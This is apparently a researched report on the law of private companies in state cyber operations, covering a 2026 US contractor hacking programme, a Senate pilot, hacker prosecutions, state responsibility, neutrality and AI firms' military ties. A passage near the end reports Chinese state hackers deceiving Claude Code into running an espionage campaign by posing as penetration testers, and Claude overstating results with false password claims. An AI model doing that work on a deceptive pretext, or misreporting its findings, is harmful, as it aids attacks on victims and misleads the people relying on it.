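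A mistake would matter most during a war. Suppose the United States is fighting a country whose hackers are attacking the US Army's supply systems, and there is no clear evidence that their government directs them. An employee who disables the hackers' servers under the programme may be harming the enemy's military operations. If the other criteria were met, she would be taking a direct part in hostilities and would lose her protection from attack while doing so. The Justice Department's approval of the work as law enforcement wouldn't change this, because the test depends on the act and its purpose.

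"Crime" is also a loose term. Baker McKenzie's *United States President authorizes private sector cyber operations program* (2026) lists ransomware, fraud and sextortion as common examples, but also economic espionage, which governments often commission. Someone asked the panel whether the programme could cover surveillance of foreign groups that try to influence US politics. Bailey said he couldn't rule it out, although he hoped existing law would forbid it.

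Kikta also thought that the memorandum protected Americans against accidental targeting but not against deliberate targeting, which is slightly too harsh. The memorandum does not rule out deliberate targeting, but any activity directed at an American must first receive whatever authorisation the law requires, from a court if necessary, and the Justice Department must review it.

### Why companies might refuse

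Companies that join take on "a lot of risk without much protection," Bailey said. The US government can't protect them from civil or criminal law in other countries, where breaking into a computer is usually an offence no matter who approved it. In the US, their protection depends on following instructions without using any discretion of their own.

Companies may also lose powers they already have. Some US laws let communications providers protect their own systems in ways that the government could not without a warrant. Bailey explained that a provider can lose some of these powers when it acts for the government, because Congress didn't intend them as a way around the constitutional limits on searches. Under the memorandum, companies in the programme may continue lawful defensive work, but those that do would have to keep it carefully separate from their work for the government.

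These risks are greatest for multinationals, which have staff and offices in many countries where a government could retaliate. Jen Ellis, of the consultancy NextJenSecurity, suggested that large companies might pay smaller, purely American ones to do the hacking, though she said it was unclear whether the rules would allow this. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies big enough to make a difference will accept such poorly defined risks. If he is right, the programme will mostly attract small specialist firms, but the memorandum's plan is to use those firms for specialised tasks and rely on large companies for capacity.

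Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology saw a conflict between the programme's aims. Companies are supposed to help the government carry out more operations, faster, but the more freely they act, the more likely they are to disrupt a government investigation. He didn't want a company "blowing up" a Justice Department case just before an indictment. Checking every operation against other agencies' plans prevents this, but takes up the time the companies were supposed to save. Leiserson could imagine the government spending billions of dollars on contractors to get results within a year, but he had seen no budget for it.

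The procedures could answer some of these questions. They were due by 11 October 2026, but as of early December the government doesn't appear to have published them or named any company that has joined. It may have finished them without saying so, since parts must follow a classified annex. Until they are public, it is hard to judge how much control the government will have. In August, CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* said the missing details would "make or break the effort". The directors must also report on the programme by 8 February 2027, but only to two White House officials.

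### A pilot for the military

The Senate's version of the annual defence act for 2027 includes the other American plan, a pilot programme in which contractors would break into foreign systems for US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for cyber operations.

| | Presidential programme | Senate pilot |
|---|---|---|
| In charge | Justice and Homeland Security departments | US Cyber Command |
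| Targets | Foreign criminal groups | Not restricted to criminals in the committee's summary |
| Permitted operations | Surveillance and effects | Gaining and keeping access |
| Whose equipment | Not specified | The contractor's own |
| Supervision | Written approval for each operation | Direct oversight by security-cleared military or Defense Department staff |
| Legal status | Signed on 12 August 2026 | Proposed |

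The Senate Armed Services Committee describes the work as "access generation and maintenance", more generally called access operations. A soldier or another government operator would have to carry out any later attack.

Hiring companies to carry out hacks would be a large change for the US military. Contractors already supply it with exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in a system. But only uniformed personnel may use them against an adversary, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Contractors at the Keyboard* (2026).

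The pilot is not yet law. The committee approved the bill on 10 June 2026 by 18 votes to 9. An attempt to bring it to the Senate floor failed on 14 July, when only 50 senators voted to limit debate and 46 voted against. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The two chambers still have to agree on a single text, which could keep, change or drop the pilot. There is no sign that Congress had passed a final act by early December.

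### Would contractors help against China?

Supporters of the pilot mainly want more people. Some experts say that China has ten times as many cyber personnel as the United States. For *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations*, Breaking Defense interviewed nine experts, including Charlie Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command. Moore argued that working closely with private companies was "the only way" to match China in numbers and quality.

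These operations need many people because so much work comes before an attack. Unlike a bomber crew, which can attack a building it has never visited, a hacker has to get into a system first, which can take months or years. The hacker then has to map the network, prepare a tool for it, and keep the access secret through every software update while waiting for an order that may never come. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford University, said one solution was to "penetrate everything that the president might want to attack". He said Cyber Command clearly couldn't do all of that itself, and the pilot seemed to be a way to do it.

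Contractors could maintain these footholds every day, leaving military staff free to concentrate on attacks. It is less clear how many extra hackers the country would gain, because people with these skills are scarce and a contractor that hires them away from the military adds little to the total. Contractors would add more by hiring people who would never join the armed forces or accept a government salary.

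Moore also argues that contractors can act faster, because a company that has built a useful tool and runs its own equipment can use the tool without waiting for the military to write requirements and buy it. He hopes Congress will eventually let contractors carry out effects operations too, under Cyber Command's direct control. Several of Breaking Defense's sources said companies were ready to do so.

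These arguments apply less well to the presidential programme. Access to a criminal group's server may be useful within days, so there is less need for people who will maintain it for years. The programme's central promise, that companies will help to stop fraud against Americans, is also unrelated to how many hackers China employs.

### Reprisals and rules

Gary Brown, a professor at National Defense University who was Cyber Command's first senior legal counsel, warned that contractors who hack from their own equipment could make themselves legitimate military targets. In peacetime, the law of war would not allow another country to attack them. But in a war with China, servers a contractor used to maintain American access to Chinese military networks would contribute to military action, and destroying them would probably offer a definite advantage. An engineer who maintained that access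 for a particular planned attack would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities.

Government equipment used for the same purpose would be a target too, but the military can put it on a base, away from civilians. A company's equipment may be in an ordinary office or a commercial data centre, among customers who know nothing about it. Using this equipment would make contractors fast, but it would also put other people at risk. A former military cyber commander told Breaking Defense that using company equipment could expose US hackers' methods too.

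Experts disagree about how provocative an access operation is in peacetime. Lin compares it to North Korea digging a tunnel under the border into South Korea without sending any troops through. Nobody would think the tunnel had a peaceful purpose, but lawyers would have to decide whether it was an attack. Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel of Cyber Command, compares it to unlocking a door without permission, which is more like a minor trespass than a burglary. He accepts that it goes a step beyond gathering intelligence, but says most US cyber operations have such limited effects that contractors wouldn't be doing anything traditionally considered provocative.

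A country that finds an intruder in its power grid can't see the intruder's intentions, though Sanger may be right about American ones. The United States had the same problem with Volt Typhoon, and its intelligence agencies concluded that China was preparing for attacks in a crisis. The US government would find it difficult to treat Chinese access to American infrastructure as a serious threat and its own contractors' access to Chinese infrastructure as a minor trespass.

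Brown also worries that the pilot could "muddy" the rules that the United States has promoted for cyberspace, including protection for civilian infrastructure, and make attacks on that infrastructure more common. The committee's summary doesn't say that contractors would target it. But other governments might copy the model with less supervision, and the United States would find it harder to object when a company like i-Soon said it was working under contract.

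### Are these companies privateers?

The US Constitution lets Congress grant "letters of marque and reprisal". Governments once used these to authorise private operators, called privateers, to attack enemy ships. Some Americans have proposed reviving the letters to let companies hack. The comparison fits in some ways. Privateers used their own ships and crews, as a contractor in the pilot would use its own equipment and staff. They also had to put up bonds for good behaviour, as companies in the presidential programme may have to.

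A privateer with a letter of marque chose which ships to chase and made its money by selling what it captured. Under the presidential programme, by contrast, a company needs written approval for each operation, and the memorandum doesn't offer it a share of any money it recovers from criminals. Moore considers direct control by military operators the pilot's main advantage over earlier proposals. i-Soon was closer to a privateer than an American contractor would be, because it sometimes picked its own targets and then looked for buyers.

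How long the difference lasts depends on supervision. The former commander who worried about exposing methods also said that overseeing the pilot would need a lot of attention from people, not AI, but that micromanagement could stifle the experiment. The memorandum requires the programme's directors to review every proposed operation, but also directs the National Coordination Center to use automation to streamline the programme where appropriate. If companies submit hundreds of proposals and a few officials approve whatever the software has sorted for them, the companies will in practice be choosing most of the targets.

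## Who can be prosecuted, and can a company's acts draw its country into a war?

A contractor who breaks into a foreign server with the US government's written approval may be safe from American prosecutors, but she has probably committed a crime in the country where the server is. As a civilian, she has no combatant immunity, so even in war an enemy that captures her can try her for computer crime. Her own country can also prosecute her, and so can a third country whose systems she attacked or passed through.

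War-crimes law applies to civilians too. Greipl and colleagues say states must criminalize cyber operations that violate humanitarian law. Humanitarian law generally binds companies' staff, not the companies themselves. But some countries allow criminal charges against companies, and Greipl and colleagues say those laws should cover technology companies as well. An opinion piece for EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project, says the International Criminal Court is investigating cybercrimes that might violate its statute. The recent cases against hackers in Russia, Europe and the United States have instead relied on national law, mainly charges of treason or computer crime.

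### Russia's treason cases

In December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced Artyom Khoroshilov, a 34-year-old physicist, to 21 years in prison. According to The Record's *Russian scientist sentenced to 21 years on treason, cyber sabotage charges* (2025), the authorities accused him of a denial-of-service attack on the Russian postal service in August 2022. He admitted downloading and running attack software but denied any contact with the IT Army of Ukraine. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that he also denied direct involvement in the attack.

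It is impossible to tell how much of Khoroshilov's 21-year sentence was for the cyberattack, because prosecutors also accused him of sending more than $9,000 to a Ukrainian charity that supports the armed forces, keeping parts for a bomb, and photographing railway lines near a military unit. He said the money was meant for relatives and civilians and the chemicals were for his garden.

Earlier that year, a court sentenced Andrei Smirnov, from the Siberian city of Belovo, to 16 years for treason. The Record's *Russia jails man for 16 years over pro-Ukraine cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* reports that prosecutors accused him of joining a group that worked for Ukrainian intelligence and of using malware against Russian systems in 2022. The prosecutors didn't say which companies or infrastructure he had damaged. A student detained the same day received six years for allegedly helping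 hacker groups linked to Ukraine's security services.

Sentences can be much shorter when prosecutors don't allege treason. A man from the Rostov region got two years and a fine of 500,000 rubles for organising a paid denial-of-service attack on a technology company, according to The Record's *Russia jails hacker for two years over cyberattack on local tech company*. The FSB, Russia's security service, didn't say who had paid him.

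These convictions are weak evidence of what the defendants did. First Department, a Russian rights group, counted at least 792 people prosecuted for treason, espionage or cooperation with foreign states since the full-scale invasion. That count covers all kinds of acts. Activists told The Record that FSB agents often start friendly conversations on social media, pretend to oppose the war, and use the replies to open a criminal case.

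Foreigners can't commit treason against Russia, but Russian prosecutors can now charge them with "assisting the enemy". In September 2026 a court in Pskov sentenced a Ukrainian man to eight and a half years in prison on this charge. Meduza's *Russia sentences Ukrainian man to 8.5 years in prison* (2026) calls this the first known case under the new law. Nothing published about the verdict suggests he was a hacker, but prosecutors could probably use the same charge against a foreign volunteer who attacked Russian systems.

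Ukraine also prosecutes hackers who work for Russia. The Kyiv Independent reported that a Ukrainian court had sentenced hackers behind more than 5,000 cyberattacks to 15 years for treason and computer crimes. The hackers weren't in custody, so their sentences will begin only if Ukraine catches them.

### Arrests and sanctions in the West

In July 2025 police in several countries acted against NoName057(16), the pro-Russian group that pays its most productive volunteers. The police disrupted more than 100 computer systems, searched 24 homes and questioned 13 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pro-Russian Cybercrime Network Demolished in Operation Eastwood*. They made one arrest in France and one in Spain. Germany issued six arrest warrants and Spain one, but the two suspected leaders live in Russia.

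Police also used Telegram to warn 1,100 participants and 17 administrators that they might be criminally liable, according to the security news site teiss. Warnings may have been a sensible response to volunteers who had treated the attacks as a game, since prosecuting all of them would have been impractical. CSIS's *How a Cyber Alliance Took Down Russian Cybercrime* concludes that the operation was highly disruptive, at least temporarily, but predicts that what was left of the group will re-form.

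The United States has one alleged member of such groups in custody, Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian extradited in 2025. She faces two indictments. One accuses her of helping Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and carries a maximum sentence of 27 years, and the other accuses her of helping NoName057(16) and carries a maximum of five. When the Justice Department announced the second indictment in December 2025, she had pleaded not guilty to both, and the court had scheduled her trials for February and April 2026.

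The indictments describe more serious harm than US officials reported in 2024. Prosecutors say Cyber Army of Russia Reborn spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water, and that its attack on a Los Angeles meat plant spoiled thousands of pounds of meat and set off an ammonia leak. They also say some of the group's members were minors.

Most of the people US prosecutors want are beyond their reach. The i-Soon employees they charged in March 2025 were at large at the time. In such cases the government can offer rewards and impose sanctions, which don't require a trial. It offered up to $10 million for information about people linked to NoName057(16), and in July 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Yuliya Pankratova and Denis Degtyarenko, whom it identified as the leader and a main hacker of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn.

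### Why Western volunteers have mostly been left alone

Western governments seem to have prosecuted very few people, if any, for attacking Russian systems on Ukraine's behalf. One reason may be that Russia hasn't pressed them to. In *With a little help from my friends*, Müller and Harnisch (2023) knew of no attempt by Russia to work with other states or Interpol against independent hackers in the first year of the full-scale war. An analyst interviewed by The Record also knew of no Russian requests for international help.

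Western governments also sympathise with Ukraine. Väljataga notes that Latvia and the Czech Republic changed their laws in 2022 to let citizens fight for it. Germany punishes people who recruit for foreign armies but not those who join. However, these policies apply to people who go to Ukraine to fight and don't legalise computer crime. When the IT Army broke into the Kremlin's telephone directory, Väljataga thought the hackers were still protected from attack but had committed a crime.

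A volunteer in Toronto is therefore relying on prosecutors' lack of interest, which could change after a peace agreement or if her attack harmed someone outside Russia. She would also risk prosecution in Russia if she travelled to a country willing to send her there.

A state would find it hard to justify calling a volunteer a mercenary, though EU Cyber Direct's opinion piece suggests a state might do so. The definition in Additional Protocol I requires a desire for private gain, and most volunteers are unpaid.

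### When a private act counts as a state's

A hacker can be guilty of a crime whether or not a government is responsible for what she did. To decide whether it is, lawyers use the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Three of them matter most here:

- Article 4 covers state organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence agencies. CERT-UA, for example, belongs to a Ukrainian government service, so its acts are Ukraine's.
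- Article 5 covers people and companies that aren't state organs but have legal authority to do a government's work, such as a private company that runs a prison.
- Article 8 covers anyone who in fact acts on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Most disputes about hackers concern Article 8. An instruction has to be specific to the act. The standard for control is less settled. The International Court of Justice requires "effective control" over the particular act, while the ICRC accepts "overall control" for organised armed groups, which means the state helps plan and supervise their operations. Greipl and colleagues say that under either standard, giving a group money or equipment isn't enough.

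The two standards could lead to different conclusions about Cyber Army of Russia Reborn. US prosecutors say that Russian military intelligence founded, funded and directed the group, and that someone using an account linked to at least one intelligence officer told its leaders what kinds of victims to attack. If this is true, Russia probably had overall control, assuming the group was organised enough for that standard to apply. But telling a group to attack water systems in general doesn't prove effective control over the attack on one town's system.

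Väljataga wrote in March 2022 that the IT Army was under Ukraine's effective control because the government had created it and partly coordinated it. That claim seems too broad, since founding a group doesn't show that officials controlled each of its attacks. The case for attribution is strongest for targets that officials chose themselves. If the "curators" who set tasks in the early weeks worked for the ministry, a post naming a bank and telling volunteers to attack it looks like a specific instruction, although subscribers were free to ignore it. If the government no longer assigns tasks, as one of its officials says, Ukraine is probably not responsible for later attacks under Article 8.

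The answer is clearer for a company in the US programme against foreign criminal groups. It acts on federal officials' instructions, so each operation would be an act of the United States even though private employees carried it out. Responsibility would be less clear if an engineer exceeded her instructions and wiped a hospital's server. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs and for bodies with governmental authority even when they exceed that authority. No equally clear rule covers private parties acting on a state's instructions, so the United States might argue that the engineer had acted on her own.

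Müller and Harnisch considered whether the work of the companies that defended Ukraine counted as an act of Ukraine or the United States. They found no evidence that either government had enough influence over the work for it to count. Some of the companies had worked closely with both governments, often without a contract.

### The duty to stop attacks from one's own territory

Under the duty of due diligence, a government that didn't order an attack may still be responsible for failing to stop it. Väljataga explains that a state breaches this duty if it could have stopped harmful attacks from its territory but deliberately or negligently failed to. Some people hinted at such an argument after the cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, which seemed to come from Russian civilians whom Russia was reluctant to investigate. But as of March 2022, no state had relied mainly on this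 duty to hold another responsible for cyberattacks.

The victim state may respond by imposing sanctions, expelling diplomats, blocking internet traffic or disrupting the systems that the attacks come from. It may not use armed force on this basis, and its response must aim to end the attacks, not to punish anyone.

Humanitarian law separately requires a state to prevent violations by civilians, but only as far as it feasibly can. Canada, for instance, could warn volunteers about the rules and investigate anyone who attacked a Russian hospital.

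### Can a company make its country a party to the war?

A company's help can't by itself make its home country a party to an armed conflict between states, because a country becomes a party only through acts that count as its own. Even if one of the company's engineers takes a direct part in hostilities, that affects her own protection but doesn't change her country's status.

Müller and Harnisch then require that the state's acts have a "direct operational link to harm the adversary" and that the state coordinate them with the country it is helping. On this view, a government doesn't become a party by sending its own security specialists to protect Ukrainian systems, training Ukrainian staff or supplying software that keeps intruders out.

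Offensive help is harder to classify. Suppose the US government hires a company to disable a server that Russian forces are using in a battle, at a time agreed with Ukrainian commanders. The operation would count as an act of the United States, harm Russian operations and be coordinated with Ukraine, so there is a good case that it would make the United States a party to the conflict. Müller and Harnisch are more cautious, saying that temporarily disabling a Russian server "may or may not" do so.

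They consider sharing intelligence much riskier than offensive cyber operations. Hacking is difficult to combine with conventional attacks, but the exact location of a ship can lead directly to its destruction. Reports that the United States had helped Ukraine locate the Russian warship *Moskva* started a serious legal debate. A private company that gives Ukraine such a location on its own initiative puts its employees' protection in question, but not its country's status.

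By February 2023 Russia had not treated any alleged US cyber operation as an act that made the United States a party to the war. This could reflect Russia's wish to avoid escalation more than its view of the law, so it is weak evidence of what Russia would accept in future. Müller and Harnisch expected Russia to pay more attention to such help as it became more effective.

### What neutrality law adds

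A country can stay out of a war and still break the law of neutrality, which limits how it may help the belligerents. Under the traditional rules, a neutral state may not supply weapons to either side, but Hague Convention V of 1907 doesn't require it to stop private companies from selling them. The state also doesn't have to stop belligerents from using telegraph and telephone cables that companies own. Any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both sides. By analogy, a neutral state could let a company sell cloud storage to a belligerent's army.

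It is different when a state allows people to launch attacks from its territory. Pwn All The Things quotes Schmitt's remarks to Zero Day about Microsoft's help for Ukraine. He said that if such help were un-neutral, the United States would be violating neutrality, not Microsoft, and that Russia would have a legal right to prevent it.

The newsletter adds that a state doesn't lose its neutrality the moment someone attacks a belligerent from its territory. Russia could tell the United States about the attack, and American police could stop it. Russia could credibly say that the United States was no longer neutral only if the United States was unwilling or unable to act.

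Many lawyers also question whether strict neutrality still applies when one side is plainly the aggressor. Müller and Harnisch describe an intermediate position called non-belligerency, in which a state helps the victim of an unlawful attack without joining the war. The United States and European countries that send Ukraine weapons already openly favour one side, so a company's cybersecurity contract adds little to any complaint about their neutrality.

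### An employee at a desk in a country not at war

An engineer in Seattle who uses targeting software to help Ukrainian forces plan a strike that night may lose her protection from attack under humanitarian law while she is helping, even though she is far from the fighting. Väljataga warned volunteers that the most serious operations could expose them to a military response across borders.

But Greipl and colleagues stress that an attack on someone in a country outside the conflict must respect the strict limits in the United Nations Charter as well as humanitarian law. A Russian missile aimed at the engineer would be a use of force against the United States. The Charter prohibits this unless the Security Council has authorised it or Russia is defending itself against an armed attack. Russia started the war unlawfully, so it can't claim self-defence against Ukraine's lawful resistance or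 against the people who help with it.

Pwn All The Things goes too far in suggesting that a breach of neutrality could give Russia a legal reason to declare war. A country's failure to stop a company isn't in itself an armed attack, and any right to prevent un-neutral acts has to be consistent with the UN Charter.

The answer is less certain when the state that wants to strike is the victim of the aggression. If hackers in a third country were helping Russia carry out deadly attacks, Ukraine might claim a right to defend itself there. Some governments accept this argument if the third country is unwilling or unable to stop the attacks, and others reject it. Even those that accept it would expect Ukraine to show that force was necessary, which would be difficult if the local police could arrest the hackers. An attack that only took a ministry's website offline by flooding it with traffic would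 fall far short of justifying a missile strike.

The Charter has not always protected people in practice. The technicians at Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates were working in a country that was not at war with Iran until Iran attacked it. Pwn All The Things thinks Russia would never fire missiles at the United States to destroy a data centre, mainly because of the consequences. An employee doing the same work in a smaller country, within range of the enemy's drones, can't rely on fear of the consequences to prevent an attack.

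## How have AI companies already been drawn into conflicts between states?

Only a handful of companies make frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Armies buy access to these models, and governments want them to protect networks. Hackers working for other governments also use them, sometimes as ordinary customers, and foreign spies are interested in the companies themselves.

### Claude in the war with Iran

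In November 2024 Anthropic, an American AI company, agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. In March 2026 the *Washington Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Claude was running inside Palantir's Maven system. The sources said Maven had used Claude to suggest hundreds of targets in Iran, supply their coordinates and rank them by importance.

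The claim that Claude helped to choose targets rests on anonymous sources, and officials have confirmed less. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region, said in March that his staff used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data and that people made the final decisions. He didn't name the tools. The military did have Claude when the war began. Hegseth said on the eve of the war that it would stay in military systems for up to six months, and Just Security cites reports that the military kept using it during the campaign.

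According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told an interviewer in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

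Amodei's answer is believable, because the military runs the model on its own classified networks, through another company's software. But a supplier that can't see how a customer uses its model will also have trouble noticing when the customer breaks the contract. Not seeing how the model is used also helps Anthropic's staff keep their protection from attack, because they train a general model and never learn which building it helped find.

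### The dispute over contract limits

Anthropic's terms ruled out two military uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, arguing that the law already limits the armed forces and that a supplier shouldn't add its own restrictions. Anthropic replied that today's models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hasn't caught up with AI. Neither restriction would have kept Claude out of Maven, where people approve the targets.

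Amodei publicly refused to give way on 26 February 2026. The next day, hours before the attack on Iran, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would label the company a "supply chain risk". The label is meant to exclude suppliers whose products an enemy could use to spy on or sabotage military systems.

It is hard to see how a product could be that dangerous and still stay in use for six months during a war. The government's best argument was that a company able to restrict or alter its model during an operation is itself a risk. Ukraine's sea drones had failed near Sevastopol because Musk would not extend Starlink's coverage, so armies have some reason to worry about this. In autumn 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. Just Security writes that the Israeli military had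 reportedly used Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and to run an OpenAI language model.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures challenged in her court. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the Constitution forbids. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the second law while it considered the case. Its judges gave more weight to the harm of interfering with how the military obtains AI during a war than to one company's financial losses. The two rulings, neither of them final, left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work for other agencies.

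OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" but said it too had limits, including on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract tied these limits mainly to existing laws and Pentagon policies. After criticism, OpenAI added wording that prohibited intentional surveillance of Americans. The Information reported in April that Google had accepted "any lawful government purpose" for classified work. Under the reported terms, the system wasn't intended for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no veto over lawful military decisions.

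OpenAI also relied on practical controls. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and send engineers with security clearances to work with the military. Sending engineers could put them in more danger. An engineer who only checks whether the military is keeping to the contract doesn't harm the enemy, but one who also helps an officer improve a target list before a strike may lose her civilian protection from attack.

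A company's refusal also matters less if its customer can easily switch to another model. US Cyber Command got its first dedicated AI budget in 2026. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the command is using the money to test commercial products and build systems that let operators switch models, even to ones developed outside the United States. The command's first AI officer, who works on both attack and defence, said he was "zero percent concerned about politics".

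### Which defenders get the strongest models first

Companies also decide who gets a model that is good at hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The 11 outside partners at the launch included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. The flaws the model had found included a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

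Six of those 11 partners had been on the Iranian Revolutionary Guards' list of targets a week earlier. Anthropic had good technical reasons to choose them, since billions of people use their software. But an enemy of the United States that had just threatened these companies could also see the project as an American company strengthening them.

The value of the head start is uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. By 9 June Anthropic had released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

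OpenAI chose a wider group of defenders, arguing in a cybersecurity action plan against confining such capabilities to "a small number of selected organizations". It said a country's resilience depends on many defenders, including banks, infrastructure operators and local governments. This is a reasonable objection to a scheme like Glasswing. The volunteers who made water tanks overflow in Texas in 2024 picked small towns, which wouldn't be early partners in such a scheme. However, giving more organisations access makes it more likely that an attacker will obtain one of their accounts.

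OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives vetted defenders access to its cybersecurity models for authorised work such as checking code and testing repairs. Some evidence suggests that such work is useful. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU used several companies' models to examine 27 software projects. The software's maintainers assessed 88 of the possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them (Zorz, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, 2026). The review covered source code, not running systems (Fox and Lion, *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month*, 2026).

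Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in software for MikroTik network equipment, some of which attackers were already exploiting. The Polish researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real devices, and the manufacturer has released fixes.

### OpenAI's work with NATO

In March 2026, shortly after its Pentagon deal, OpenAI was considering a contract for NATO's unclassified networks, according to *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks, source says* (Cygnus, 2026). On 17 November, OpenAI announced that NATO's communications agency was giving the alliance's core institutions access to its advanced cybersecurity models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* puts NATO's use at up to 300 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, a month. *ChatGPT idzie do wojska. NATO ujawnia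 potężną współpracę z OpenAI* (Spider's Web, 2026) points out that this figure doesn't measure how many flaws NATO has repaired.

French, German and Polish agencies also have access to OpenAI's Daybreak, as does Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which helped start the IT Army. The ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure, so OpenAI now supplies a country at war. The restriction to civilian systems lowers the legal risk for any employee who helps, unless the army relies on the same systems.

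NATO has also rehearsed with these tools. From 2 to 6 November, more than 250 specialists from over 40 countries took part in Crossed Swords, an exercise that NATO CCDCOE runs in Tallinn. For the first time, it had a separate course in which participants built, ran and evaluated AI agents. They used Daybreak and models running on local computers, and the organisers stressed human oversight.

OpenAI describes Daybreak as a tool for "trusted defenders", while *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the exercise as training in offensive operations. Both descriptions can be true, because defenders practise attacks to learn how to stop them. But an agent that can find a flaw and prove that it is exploitable can do much of what an attacker needs. *Crossed Swords and AI* (Hladky, 2025), a presentation by the deputy director of the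 previous year's exercise, lists offensive units "under command" and others made up of "volunteers". The planners therefore seem to expect groups like the IT Army to take part in a future conflict.

*OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI helped NATO's operators build and deploy their agents. During a war, an engineer would keep her protection from attack if she taught officers how to build agents in general, but she would probably lose it if she helped them set one up for a break-in at an enemy headquarters that evening. The two jobs could look almost the same on her screen, so she would need to know what the agent was for.

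AI companies also take part in discussions about strategy. In April 2026 the US Army invited 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for an exercise on using AI agents in cyber defence. Their companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

### State hackers as customers

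In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that one of its customers was probably a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how the group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model Claude write and run programs. The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They split the work into small tasks and told Claude it was helping a security company test its clients' defences.

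Claude examined the targets' systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers got into only a few of the targets. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results.

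Anthropic closed the accounts and warned the victims. Some security researchers complained that it had not published the technical traces that would let others check its claims. The company also has an interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it catches people who misuse them. But the failures it reported make its claims somewhat more credible.

State hackers are harder for any company to block when they use a model that anyone can download. In July 2025, CERT-UA described malware that used a language model to generate commands to run on an infected computer. It linked the malware to APT28, a group in Russia's military intelligence. The model was Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released for anyone to download, and the malware reached it through Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models. Hugging Face could close an account, but it couldn't take Qwen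 away from people who had already downloaded it.

A year later, AI was involved in more stages of such operations. In November 2026, *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported Google's findings, which included a break-in in the American aerospace industry that involved an AI hacking tool. Chinese and North Korean hackers were also using AI to analyse stolen information, pose as recruiters and spread through networks.

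A company doesn't join a conflict just because a hacker misuses its product without its knowledge. The case is harder once its staff find out. Suppose that during a war, an employee closes an enemy military unit's account while the unit is breaking into a network. She stops a military operation, but only by withdrawing a service, so she has a better claim to keep her civilian protection than an engineer who fights off intruders inside an army's network. The enemy may still treat them both the same way.

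### Spies and the laboratories

A trained model's weights, the very large set of numbers it consists of, are worth stealing because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's permission or safeguards. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* investigation of how the companies protect their secrets. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and keeps parts of its offices behind turnstiles and in "tented spaces". Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

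Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, it told investors that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to try. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined. An honest researcher can thus be drawn into a spying operation through threats or deception.

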